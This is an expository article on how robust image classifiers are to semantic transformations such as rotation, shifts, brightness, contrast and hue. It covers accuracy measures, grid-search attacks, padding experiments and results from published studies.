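# Robustness of image classifiers to rotation, scale, brightness and other semantic transformations

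## What semantic transformations are and how robustness to them is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "tabby cat". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose numerical settings are adjusted by training on labelled examples. They are usually scored by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images they label correctly. It measures performance only on pictures much like those in the test set. If a photographer tilts the camera by a few degrees, steps closer or waits until dusk, the classifier may mislabel a stop sign that a person would still recognise. Robustness means that the label stays correct when the picture changes but its subject does not.

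An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels high and 224 wide has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, 150,528 numbers in all. This is a common input size for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Here, each number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full intensity), x is the whole list, y is the correct label, and f(x) is the label that the classifier returns.

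### Adversarial examples and the pixel norm

Research on robustness developed around adversarial examples rather than more ordinary changes such as a tilted camera. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made from a real one by a small, well-crafted perturbation, with the aim of getting a wrong output. For example, an altered photograph of a panda might look identical to the original, yet the network no longer returns "panda".

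The standard formulation, which Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, sets out, is an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for a list of changes δ, one for each number in the image, that makes the classifier's loss (a measure of how wrong its output is) as large as possible, subject to

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is a norm, a single number for the total size of the change, and ε is a fixed limit. Two norms dominate. The maximum norm is the largest change to any one value. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.

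Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a reasonable argument for the maximum norm in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images often store 8 bits per value and so discard everything finer than 1/255 of the range. They reasoned that a classifier should not react to a perturbation that stays below this precision everywhere. They also explained why classifiers do react. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing every input by ε in the direction that raises the output will raise it by εmn. This increase grows with the number of inputs while the maximum norm stays at ε, so many imperceptible changes add up to a large effect. With an ε of 0.007, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, gave to an ImageNet photograph.

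Researchers also chose norm-bounded perturbations for convenience. If ε is small enough, they don't have to ask people whether the altered picture still shows a panda. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes norm-bounded perturbation as a "toy game" that is good for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but irrelevant to most practical purposes.

The norm is a poor stand-in for human perception. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one in any of these norms. They also looked for a real product whose attacker would need to make an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling case. A more realistic attacker is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the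 video or films it off a television screen to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers don't mind even large changes in pixel values, because the content survives.

### Changes with a few parameters

A semantic transformation is a change of an image that a few meaningful parameters describe. In symbols,

x′ = T(x, k), with k in K

where T is a fixed procedure such as "rotate", k is the parameter (an angle, a zoom factor, a brightness shift, or several of these together) and K is the set of permitted parameter values.

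Brightness and contrast are the simplest case, since each new value depends only on the old value at the same place:

x′ᵢ = c · xᵢ + b

with any result below 0 or above 1 cut off at the limit. Setting c = 1 leaves a pure brightness shift b; setting b = 0 leaves a pure change of contrast. Some software stretches contrast around the picture's average grey instead of around black, so the same c can produce different pictures in two experiments.

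Rotation and scaling move things about, and the computation runs backwards. For each pixel of the new image, the program works out which point of the old image should supply its value. With u counting columns to the right of the image's centre and v counting rows above it, a counterclockwise rotation by the angle θ is

x′(u, v) = x(u cos θ + v sin θ, −u sin θ + v cos θ)

and an enlargement by the factor s is

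x′(u, v) = x(u/s, v/s).

Suppose the angle is 10 degrees. The pixel 100 columns to the right of the centre then takes its value from a point 98.5 columns to the right and 17.4 rows below. No pixel sits there, so the program has to interpolate, that is, compute a value for a position between the original pixels. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, mixes the four surrounding pixels according to how near they are. For a point that lies a fraction p of the way from column i to column i+1 and a fraction q of the way from row j to row j+1,

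x(i+p, j+q) = (1−p)(1−q) · x(i, j) + p(1−q) · x(i+1, j) + (1−p)q · x(i, j+1) + pq · x(i+1, j+1).

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, follow one pixel in a picture of a stop sign as the camera turns sideways by up to 10 degrees. At one angle in that range, the pixel at position (34, 47) takes its value from the point (34.4, 53.5). Here p is 0.4 and q is 0.5, so the four neighbours have weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. As the camera turns, the source point moves across the sign and the pixel changes from black through white to grey. A smooth change in angle can therefore make a pixel's value change erratically, which is a large part of why robustness to such transformations is difficult to prove.

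Interpolation blurs the image slightly, so rotating it by 10 degrees and back does not restore the original exactly. Rotation also leaves corners for which the original image has no pixel values, and experimenters often fill these with black. A classifier tested on rotated images could therefore fail because of the rotation, the blur or the black corners.

### A brightness change in numbers

Take the 224 by 224 colour image and add 0.1 to every value, assuming that none exceeds 0.9 to begin with, so that nothing gets cut off. Every value changes by the same amount, so the maximum norm of the change is 0.1, or 25.5/255. The Euclidean norm is

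√(150,528 × 0.1²) = 0.1 × 387.98 ≈ 38.8.

Nobody would relabel the slightly brighter picture, but the change is huge by the standards of norm-bounded research. The public leaderboard introduced in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) allows a maximum-norm change of 4/255 on ImageNet. For the 32 by 32 pictures in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it allows 8/255 in the maximum norm or 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. These limits are still in use in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 models, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses 224 by 224 classifiers trained against changes of up to 4/255.

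The brightness shift is therefore more than six times the ImageNet budget, which allows a shift of at most about 0.016, less than 2% of the range. Comparing the shift's Euclidean norm of 38.8 with the Euclidean budget of 0.5 would exaggerate the difference, because the norm grows with the number of pixels and that budget is meant for small images. On a 32 by 32 colour image, the same shift has a Euclidean norm of about 5.5, which is still eleven times the budget.

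Raising ε to 25.5/255 would include the uniform shift, but it would also include every pattern in which 150,528 values each move up or down independently by as much as 0.1, and a classifier would have to withstand all of them. Durand and colleagues make the same objection about proofs of robustness, where a norm ball big enough to hold the transformed images holds so many others that the resulting bounds are too loose to prove anything. The brightness shift has only one parameter, b, and as b increases from 0 to 0.1, the image moves along a line segment in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

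Training and proofs that cover only perturbations with small norms therefore give no assurance about such changes, which do cause errors. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) reports that an attacker who picks brightness changes at random within ±40% reduces an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

The small number of parameters also makes testing easier. A tester can quickly try a thousand brightness shifts on one image, but cannot exhaustively search a norm ball in 150,528 dimensions. This advantage shrinks as parameters are added, since ten settings each for horizontal shift, vertical shift, angle and zoom already make 10,000 combinations. Even the finest grid leaves gaps, because angles and zoom factors vary continuously.

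### Tolerance and operating conditions

Someone has to specify the set K of parameters for which the classifier must stay correct. If it must stay correct for every parameter in K, that range is the tolerance, for instance rotations between −10 and +10 degrees combined with brightness shifts between −0.1 and +0.1. "Robust to rotation" means very little without a stated tolerance.

The range of transformations a classifier is meant to tolerate can be too wide. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a classifier that still returned "6" would be wrong. The range can also be too narrow for the conditions in which the system has to work, and training within narrow limits may not help beyond them. In an example from Modas, data augmentation (training on randomly transformed copies of the training images) with random rotations of up to 10 degrees might not protect a classifier against larger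 rotations.

The operational design domain is the natural source for the right range. It states the conditions under which the makers of a system intend it to work, such as weather, light, distance and camera angle. These physical conditions have to be converted into tolerances for changes in the image, which is easy for some of them. If a camera must read a sign from anywhere between 20 and 80 metres away, the sign appears four times as large at the near end as at the far end, so the tolerance for scaling has to span a factor of four. A camera mount that may sit 3 degrees off level gives a rotation of 3 degrees. Other conditions are harder to convert. Falling snow, for example, has no single obvious parameter. Rotation and scaling within the image plane also cannot reproduce the change of perspective when a camera moves to one side, which is why Durand and colleagues use the camera's own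 position and angles as parameters.

### Average-case, worst-case and certified accuracy

Given a transformation and a tolerance, there are several ways to score a classifier on n test images x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ. Below, 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and Σᵢ is the sum over all test images.

Average-case accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ Probability[f(T(xᵢ, k)) = yᵢ], with k drawn at random from K

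Worst-case accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(T(xᵢ, k)) = yᵢ for every k that the tester tried in K]

Certified accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[there is a proof that f(T(xᵢ, k)) = yᵢ for every k in K]

Behind the second formula stands an ideal quantity, the exact worst-case accuracy, in which the tester has somehow tried every k in K. Computing it is usually out of reach. For norm-bounded perturbations, Croce and colleagues note, the problem is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general) even for networks with a single layer. Attacks therefore approach the exact figure from above and proofs approach it from below:

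certified ≤ exact worst-case ≤ measured worst-case, and exact worst-case ≤ average-case.

If a valid proof covers an image, no parameter in K can cause an error on it, so every certified image also counts towards the exact worst-case accuracy. Other images may be just as safe even though the proof method is too weak to show it. Testing fewer parameters finds fewer errors, which raises the measured worst-case accuracy. An image that fails at a single value of k scores 0 in the worst case, but its average score falls only by the probability of drawing a k that causes an error.

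An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose the tolerance is ±30 degrees and a classifier labels every test image correctly at every angle except those between 12 and 13 degrees. Its average-case accuracy over uniformly drawn angles is 59/60, or 98.3%, but its exact worst-case accuracy and certified accuracy are both zero. A tester who tries angles at 5-degree intervals from −30 to 30 misses the bad band and reports a worst-case accuracy of 100%, higher than the average. A search that includes many random draws from the same range rarely reports a worst case above the average, but it can still miss a narrow band, so measured worst-case accuracy depends on how thorough the search is. Overestimates of this kind have occurred in the norm-bounded literature, where Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that proved less robust than first reported once other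 researchers attacked them harder.

The right measure depends on how the classifier will be used. The maker of an app that sorts holiday photographs faces natural variation and needs average-case accuracy, with angles drawn from the way people actually tilt their phones. RobustBench similarly scores common image corruptions as a plain average over types and severities, with no attacker. If somebody gains from an error and can choose the angle, worst-case accuracy is the right measure. A safety case, a manufacturer's documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, needs certified accuracy, because a failed attack does not rule out an error that a better attack would find. A certificate covers only the test images and the exact T in the formula, including the blur and black corners T produces, so it does not cover a new photograph from the camera, which is neither a test image nor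 an output of T.

### Early work

Researchers sought invariance, meaning an output that does not change when the input is transformed, long before the literature on adversarial examples and the first large study of rotation and shift attacks. *Tangent Prop*, by Simard, Victorri and colleagues, appeared in 1991 and used 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits. Rotating a digit through all angles traces a curve in the space of pixel values. The method rotates the digit by a tiny angle with interpolation, subtracts the original image and divides by the angle, which gives the curve's direction at the original image. Training then penalises any change in the network's output along that direction. The rival approach was data augmentation, which adds rotated copies to the training data. Simard and colleagues called it the "distortion model" and traced it to work by Baird in 1990. On a small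 artificial problem, their own method converged after 1,300 passes through the data, against 8,000 for the distorted copies, but it secures invariance only close to the original image.

*Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) scored a classifier by the smallest geometric transformation that changes its label. It measured size as the length of the path the image follows as it is gradually transformed, divided by the norm of the original image. The score compares new labels with the classifier's original label, not the correct one, so a classifier that labeled every image "cat" would be perfectly invariant but useless. Classifiers with similar accuracy can still have different scores. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a convolutional network and a classifier built on fixed filters had nearly equal error rates, 0.7% and 0.8%, but invariance scores for shifts of 1.7 and 2.1. On CIFAR-10,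 adding a third layer to a network lowered its error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but greatly increased its invariance. Even so, for images with average or lower scores, the combination of shift, rotation and zoom that changed the three-layer network's label was hardly perceptible. A follow-up, *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017), kept the smallest-transformation score and added a second one for random transformations, based on how often those of a given size cause an error.

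## Rotations and shifts that fool CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers

Fawzi and Frossard asked how small a transformation could be and still change a label. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) instead fixed a range of rotations and shifts and counted the images that a classifier gets wrong under at least one transformation in that range. Their paper, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. The classifiers they tested are now old, but their search method and their explanation of why a more sophisticated search failed still matter to anyone who tests a classifier.

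### Three ways to search the same range

The transformation turns the picture around its centre by an angle θ and then moves it by δu columns and δv rows, so that the pixel at (u, v) lands at

(u cos θ − v sin θ + δu, u sin θ + v cos θ + δv).

Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width in each direction. The maximum shift is 3 pixels for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and 24 pixels for ImageNet photographs 299 pixels wide. Black fills the empty areas. They chose these limits to keep the altered picture visually similar to the original, so the limits are not based on any product's working conditions.

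Their first attack came from norm-bounded research. It computes the slope of the loss with respect to each of the three parameters and takes small steps uphill. For the angle, the slope is

∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂x′ᵢ) · (∂x′ᵢ/∂θ)

where L is the loss, x′ᵢ is one value of the transformed image and the sum runs over all of them. The attack starts at a random setting and takes 200 steps, each 1% of the parameter's range. It needs full access to the network's internals.

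The second attack is a grid search over every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, 775 settings in all. It succeeds on an image if any setting causes an error. The third draws 10 settings at random and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. For both, an attacker only has to submit images and read the classifier's output. Other researchers adopted the grid as a test, for instance in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020).

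The table gives the accuracy of classifiers with standard training. The MNIST classifier is a small convolutional network, and the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers are residual networks, a common design.

| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
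| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 settings | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The second row gives average-case accuracy and shows that rotations and shifts cause errors even when no attacker chooses them. A CIFAR-10 classifier that mislabels 7% of unaltered pictures mislabels 39% after a random rotation and shift. The 39% figure probably overstates the error rate in everyday use, since the angles are spread evenly up to 30 degrees and few people tilt a camera that far.

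The last row is measured worst-case accuracy. The grid includes the unaltered picture, so any image classified correctly under every transformation in the grid was also classified correctly to begin with. At least one transformation in the grid therefore fools the classifiers on 97% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 59% of the ImageNet photographs that they originally got right. True worst-case accuracy may be even lower, because the grid tests only angles 2 degrees apart and, for ImageNet, shifts 12 pixels apart. *Lost in Translation* (2024) finds that a shift of one pixel is enough to cause errors in much newer models.

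Rotations reduce accuracy more than shifts do. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 66.2% under a grid of shifts alone and 24.7% under a grid of rotations alone. On MNIST, it is 89.8% under shifts alone and 71.0% under rotations alone. The two MNIST error rates add up to only 39%, but the combined grid causes errors on 74% of the digits, so testing each transformation separately would miss almost half of the failures.

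The errors are also unevenly spread over the images. On ImageNet, 47.8% of photographs are classified correctly under all ten random transformations. Only about 1% would be if every photograph had the same 63.4% chance of being classified correctly on each try and the tries were independent. Many photographs are classified correctly under nearly every transformation in the range, while others are often misclassified. Engstrom and colleagues likewise found that most images are misclassified at only a few settings on the grid, but a significant fraction are misclassified at 20% or more of them.

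### Why following the gradient fails

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, classifier accuracy after a 200-step gradient attack is within two percentage points of accuracy after one random transformation. The attack starts from a random transformation, so the gradient steps add almost nothing. The attack is more effective on MNIST, but trying ten random transformations still lowers accuracy further.

Gradient steps are the standard tool for norm-bounded attacks, where earlier work had found that climbs from different starting points tend to reach similarly high losses. To see why gradient steps worked poorly for rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against angle and sideways shift. These surfaces have many local maxima, points from which every small step lowers the loss, and many of these maxima are low. An attack that only climbs gets stuck on one of them.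 The MNIST surfaces have fewer maxima but large flat regions, where the slope gives no useful direction.

They also marked the angles that cause errors for 50 random ImageNet photographs. These angles lie in scattered bands with correct answers in between, rather than in one block beyond some critical tilt. A classifier might get a photograph wrong at 8 degrees, right at 14 and wrong again at 20.

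Interpolation probably contributes to this, since each new pixel depends on only four of the old ones at any given angle, and so does its slope. At the edge of a 299-pixel photograph, one degree of rotation moves the source point by 2.6 pixels, so within half a degree the new pixel depends on a different set of old ones and the slope is no longer accurate. Engstrom and colleagues also suspect the small number of parameters. An attacker who can adjust all 268,203 values of such a photograph separately can usually find another value that increases the loss when one stops helping, but an attacker with only three parameters may have no way to increase it further.

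One CIFAR-10 classifier has a worst-case accuracy of 62.7% under a gradient-based search for the worst rotations and shifts, but only 2.8% under a grid search. Engstrom and colleagues say it is unclear how close the results of *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, which also searches with gradients, come to those of an exhaustive search.

### What the padding experiments rule out

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether classifiers fail because rotating or shifting a picture pushes part of it out of the frame. They put every picture on a larger black canvas, so that no transformation removed anything, and trained new classifiers on the padded pictures. Grid search over rotations and shifts still reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet, so lost content can't be the main cause of the errors.

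The black areas left by rotating or shifting an image could also explain the errors. A further CIFAR-10 experiment filled these areas with a mirror image of the picture. The standard classifier scored 5.4% under the grid with mirrored filling and 8.1% with black, so it fails even without black corners. (The main experiment's figure for black filling is 2.8%, so the two setups are not quite comparable.) But a classifier trained on randomly transformed copies with black filling scored 59.9% under the grid when the test used black filling and 40.6% when it used mirroring, so part of what it learned was evidently specific to the black corners.

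Neither experiment removes the blur that interpolation adds, but the ImageNet shifts give some evidence about its effect. The grid moves those photographs by 12 or 24 whole pixels, which in principle requires no interpolation. On the black canvas, where no part of the image is cut off, these shifts alone reduced accuracy from 73.6% to 28.0%.

### Whether resistance to pixel noise carries over

Adversarial training means training a classifier on the altered copy of each image that it currently handles worst. Engstrom and colleagues ran the same grid on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers that had been adversarially trained against changes with a small maximum norm.

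On MNIST, norm training lowered accuracy under the grid from 26.0% to 1.2%. Shifts account for the difference. The norm-trained and standard classifiers did about equally well against rotations alone (72.0% and 71.0%), but against shifts alone the norm-trained one dropped to 34.1% and the standard one only to 89.8%. On CIFAR-10, norm training raised accuracy under the grid from 2.8% to 6.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 80.2%. Training on rotated and shifted pictures helped far more, raising grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 69.2% when each training step used the worst of ten random transformations.

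Engstrom and colleagues then added norm-bounded noise to the rotated and shifted pictures. The total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the losses from each attack alone. This suggests that the attacks exploit largely separate weaknesses, because if they exploited the same one, most of the pictures vulnerable to the noise should already have been misclassified after rotation and shifting.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, built an artificial problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, in which the two kinds of robustness conflict. One pixel at a known position has an average value of y and is a strong clue to the class. Each of d other pixels has an average value of yη, where η = α/√d for a constant α, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One such pixel is nearly worthless as a clue. However, the sum of all d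 pixels has an average of yα√d and a standard deviation of √d, so its average lies α standard deviations from zero on the correct side, which makes the sum a good clue if α is large.

Changing every pixel by 2η reverses the average of each weak pixel, and so of their sum, but hardly affects the strong pixel. A small rotation or shift does the opposite, since it leaves the sum alone but moves the strong pixel to one of N other places (49 for shifts of up to 3 pixels). A classifier that relies on the strong pixel therefore resists noise and fails under shifts, and one that relies on the sum has the opposite problem. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no cleverer classifier escapes. Averaged over the two attacks, the error rate is at least

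1/2 − O(1/√N)

where the O term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as N grows. Guessing gives 1/2.

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real photographs are much more complicated than this, and the conflict was milder in their experiments. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained against noise of up to 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy against noise, but only 8.7% when the attacker could choose between noise and a rotation with a shift. Training on whichever attack was worse for each image raised the 8.7% to 65.7%. One classifier can therefore resist both attacks to a useful degree, though its accuracy is about five points lower than when resisting noise alone.

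The classifier is less accurate against an attacker who combines rotation and shift with noise. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation and shift with weaker noise, keeping the total budget the same, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, and on MNIST from 83.8% to 62.6%. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) tested other ways of training against such combinations, but its best method still did worse than specialised classifiers in all but one setting.

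### Is norm-bounded research worth the effort?

These results matter for an older dispute about norm-bounded defences. Gilmer and colleagues object to these defences partly because the norm matches human perception poorly. Another of their objections is that attackers have easier options. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, and the cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

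Another is what they call the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the classifier gets an ordinary picture wrong. Many norm-bounded defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. In Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the standard classifier got 7.4% of unaltered pictures wrong, and the norm-trained one got 19.8% wrong.

Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the best MNIST defence of the time by changing only background pixels, without limiting the size of the change. The digits remained clear, but the classifier got every one wrong. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the classifier, after a median of six tries. Gilmer and colleagues recommend testing on random transformations, including types withheld from training, and call the rotations and shifts of Engstrom and colleagues a good start.

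One of the co-authors, Ian Goodfellow, dissents within the paper. He argues that an ordinary test set doesn't reflect deployment either, and that an error an attacker can reproduce at will may matter more than its frequency suggests. He recommends estimating how often attackers will appear and choosing the classifier with the best overall accuracy. This is sensible, but it doesn't justify norm training as protection against rotations. With the CIFAR-10 figures above, the norm-trained classifier is more accurate overall only if at least 79% of pictures come from an attacker who searches the grid, and at 79% both classifiers are right about a fifth of the time.

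In *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) answer yes, although they grant that the practical impact of this research remains unclear. They regard resistance to small pixel changes as a minimum requirement in security-critical uses. They also cite findings that this resistance can improve robustness to other changes, but for rotations and shifts, the experiments above mostly suggest the opposite.

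They also argue that nobody can formally specify when two pictures have the same meaning. A second network could be used to compare the pictures, but an attacker could fool both networks at once. This argument is strong for similarity in general, but it doesn't apply to a rotation of up to 30 degrees, which has an exact definition and can be checked without a second network.

Their case for certification is better, because a valid proof rules out the later attacks that broke many defences. But the proofs cover only very small changes. Mangal and colleagues illustrate the field's progress with a Euclidean limit of 36/255. On a 3,072-value CIFAR-10 picture, a uniform brightness change stays within this limit only if it is smaller than 0.65/255, less than one step of an 8-bit image. Proofs can also be slow to compute. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026),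 the slowest method certifies 86% of inputs to a network with one hidden layer and takes 329 minutes per image, while a much faster one certifies 52% and takes about 19 seconds. The software can also contain errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes two bugs and a rounding problem in an existing certifier, one of which could let an attacker pass off a fragile model as robust.

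The strongest argument from Mangal and colleagues is that researchers can adapt proof methods developed for pixel noise to rotations and shifts. The rotated versions of a picture don't form a norm ball in pixel space, but their parameters can. An angle within ±30 degrees and two shifts within ±3 pixels form a three-dimensional box, which after rescaling is a ball in the maximum norm. This is a good reason to continue the mathematical work, but not to expect a classifier trained against pixel noise to classify pictures from a tilted camera correctly. On that question, the evidence favours Gilmer and colleagues.

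## Changes of brightness, contrast and colour

Changes of light or colour alter pixels' values but not their positions. They are simpler than rotations, which move pixels, mix neighbouring values and leave empty corners, but classifiers fail under them too. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier on nearly every picture just by recolouring the pictures.

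### Shifting every colour by the same amount

Hosseini and Poovendran describe a pixel by its hue, saturation and value instead of its red, green and blue levels. Hue is a position from 0 to 1 on a colour wheel that runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. Saturation is how vivid the colour is, from 0 (grey) to 1. Value is the largest of the red, green and blue levels. An orange pixel with red 1, green 0.5 and blue 0 has a hue of 1/12, a saturation of 1 and a value of 1.

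The attack adds one number, δH, to the hue of every pixel and another, δS, to every saturation:

H′ = (H + δH) mod 1, S′ = S + δS, V′ = V

where "mod 1" means that a hue beyond 1 starts again at 0, and S′ stops at 0 and 1. Adding 1/3 to the hue turns the orange pixel bluish green (red 0, green 1, blue 0.5). Because all pixels shift together, the picture gains no speckle and the outlines survive. People name objects by shape more than by colour, so a green horse is still a horse.

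On try i, counting from 0, the attacker draws δH at random from the whole hue wheel and δS at random from between −i/1000 and i/1000. The first try therefore changes only the hue, and large changes of saturation become possible only late in the search. The search stops when the label changes or after 1,000 tries.

Hosseini and Poovendran's recolouring attack cut the accuracy of VGG16, a widely used convolutional network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first try fooled the network on more than 14% of the pictures. When they tried to force particular wrong labels, they succeeded 35.4% of the time, or for about three of the nine wrong classes per picture on average. A network adversarially trained against pixel noise did hardly better than VGG16, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. Training VGG16 on randomly recoloured copies helped far more, giving an accuracy of 69.1% under attack and 89.9% on clean pictures.

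The attack can change an image's apparent brightness as well as its colour, even though it keeps the value fixed. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 1, but yellow looks much lighter. Removing all saturation from the orange pixel turns it white.

These results are from 2018 and from pictures 32 pixels wide. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, repeated the attack on ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer residual network) trained against noise of up to 4/255. The attack succeeded on only 14.2% of the photographs. However, the experiment included only photographs that showed a single object and that the network classified correctly with the highest confidence, so the low rate is not good evidence that classifiers have improved.

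Fazlija and colleagues also asked 74 people to rate altered and unaltered photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The photographs that had fooled the network averaged −1.06 and the unaltered ones 0.92. The two averages had to be within 0.2 of each other for the attack to count as imperceptible. Hosseini and Poovendran had called their changes natural-looking and not visible, but the ratings show that this is wrong on ImageNet. The ratings don't test their separate claim that the object stays recognisable.

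### What clipping destroys

Brightness and contrast are simpler than colour. With a contrast factor c and a brightness shift b, each value x becomes c · x + b. As long as every result stays between 0 and 1, the change destroys nothing apart from small rounding errors. A program can even undo it without knowing b or c. If the original picture has average value μ and standard deviation σ, the altered one has average cμ + b and standard deviation cσ, so for any positive c

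(x′ᵢ − (cμ + b)) / (cσ) = (xᵢ − μ) / σ.

A classifier that first rescaled every picture in this way would be perfectly invariant to brightness and contrast, though no similar step can exactly undo a rotation. Most classifiers instead subtract fixed averages computed from their training set, so changes in brightness and contrast still reach the network.

The repair fails once values clip at 0 or 1, because pixels that once differed become equal and no calculation can recover the difference.

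Suppose a white line runs across a concrete road. In a sunlit picture, the concrete has a pixel value of 0.85 and the line 0.95. In a picture taken at dusk, the values are 0.25 and 0.35. We then shift the pixel values in both pictures by 0.2.

| Picture | Concrete | Line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlit, original | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Sunlit, brightened | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Dusk, original | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
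| Dusk, brightened | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The line has vanished from the sunlit picture, and subtracting 0.2 afterwards does not bring it back, because every pixel becomes 0.80. The dusk picture has lost no detail, and its line would remain under any brightening below 0.75. Darkening erases the dusk line first, at a shift of −0.35, and the sunlit line only at −0.95.

A tolerance of ±0.2 is therefore mild for one picture but impossible to meet for the sunlit one. If the label depends on the line, no classifier can reliably label the sunlit picture correctly after it is brightened, but the error still lowers the classifier's worst-case accuracy. A fair test must set limits for each picture or leave out pictures that people can no longer recognise.

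Clipping also makes it unsafe to test brightness and contrast separately and add up the results. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, look at the margin, which is the classifier's score for its current label minus its score for a competing label. When the margin falls below zero, the current label loses. For small changes the margin moves by about Σᵢ gᵢ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ), where gᵢ is the slope of the margin with respect to value i. Without clipping, this sum equals

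b Σᵢ gᵢ + (c − 1) Σᵢ gᵢxᵢ

so the effect of brightness and the effect of contrast simply add. A pixel that is already at 1 behaves differently. Its value changes by

min(0, b + c − 1)

that is, by b + c − 1 if this is negative and otherwise not at all. Brightening by 0.1 leaves the pixel at 1. Lowering the contrast factor to 0.9 takes it down to 0.9. Doing both gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so the pixel doesn't change, although the separate results add up to a drop of 0.1.

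The main experiments of Bounja and Sakat concern rotations and shifts, where interpolation produces a similar interaction. They used 256 photographs, half of them chosen because the classifier was close to changing their label, and moved them by fractions of a pixel. Predictions that combined the separate effects were wrong about whether the label would change in 11.97% of cases, compared with 10.23% for predictions that also included the interaction. The interaction is real, but it accounts for a small part of the error. For brightness and contrast, they establish the mechanism but do not show how often it changes a label.

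### Brightness, contrast and rotation together

An image can change in several ways at once, as when a camera tilts at dusk. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, built an attack that changes hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast one after another, with norm-bounded noise as an optional sixth change. The attack adjusts each parameter by gradient steps and searches for the most damaging order.

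The order of transformations matters partly because of clipping. For a pixel at 0.8, a brightness shift of 0.3 and a contrast factor of 0.5, brightening first clips the pixel to 1, and the contrast change then halves it to 0.5. Changing the contrast first lowers the pixel to 0.4, and brightening then raises it to 0.7. Brightening an image after rotating it also turns the empty corners grey, whereas they stay black if the image is brightened first.

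Six changes can be applied in 720 different orders, so trying them all would be slow. The attack instead gives each change a weight for each place in the sequence and blends the results using these weights. It then adjusts the weights to increase the classifier's loss and converts them into a single order. The five semantic transformations reduced a standard ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 31.2% in random order and to 20.6% in the order the attack found.

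Hsiung and colleagues also added the changes one at a time. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of two ResNet-50 classifiers, one with standard training and one trained first against pixel noise and then on the combined attack.

| Changes available to the attacker | Standard training | Combined training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| Hue, saturation | 45.8% | 48.2% |
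| Hue, saturation, rotation | 33.4% | 44.5% |
| The same plus brightness | 25.8% | 42.2% |
| The same plus contrast | 21.1% | 38.9% |
| The same plus pixel noise | 0.0% | 11.8% |

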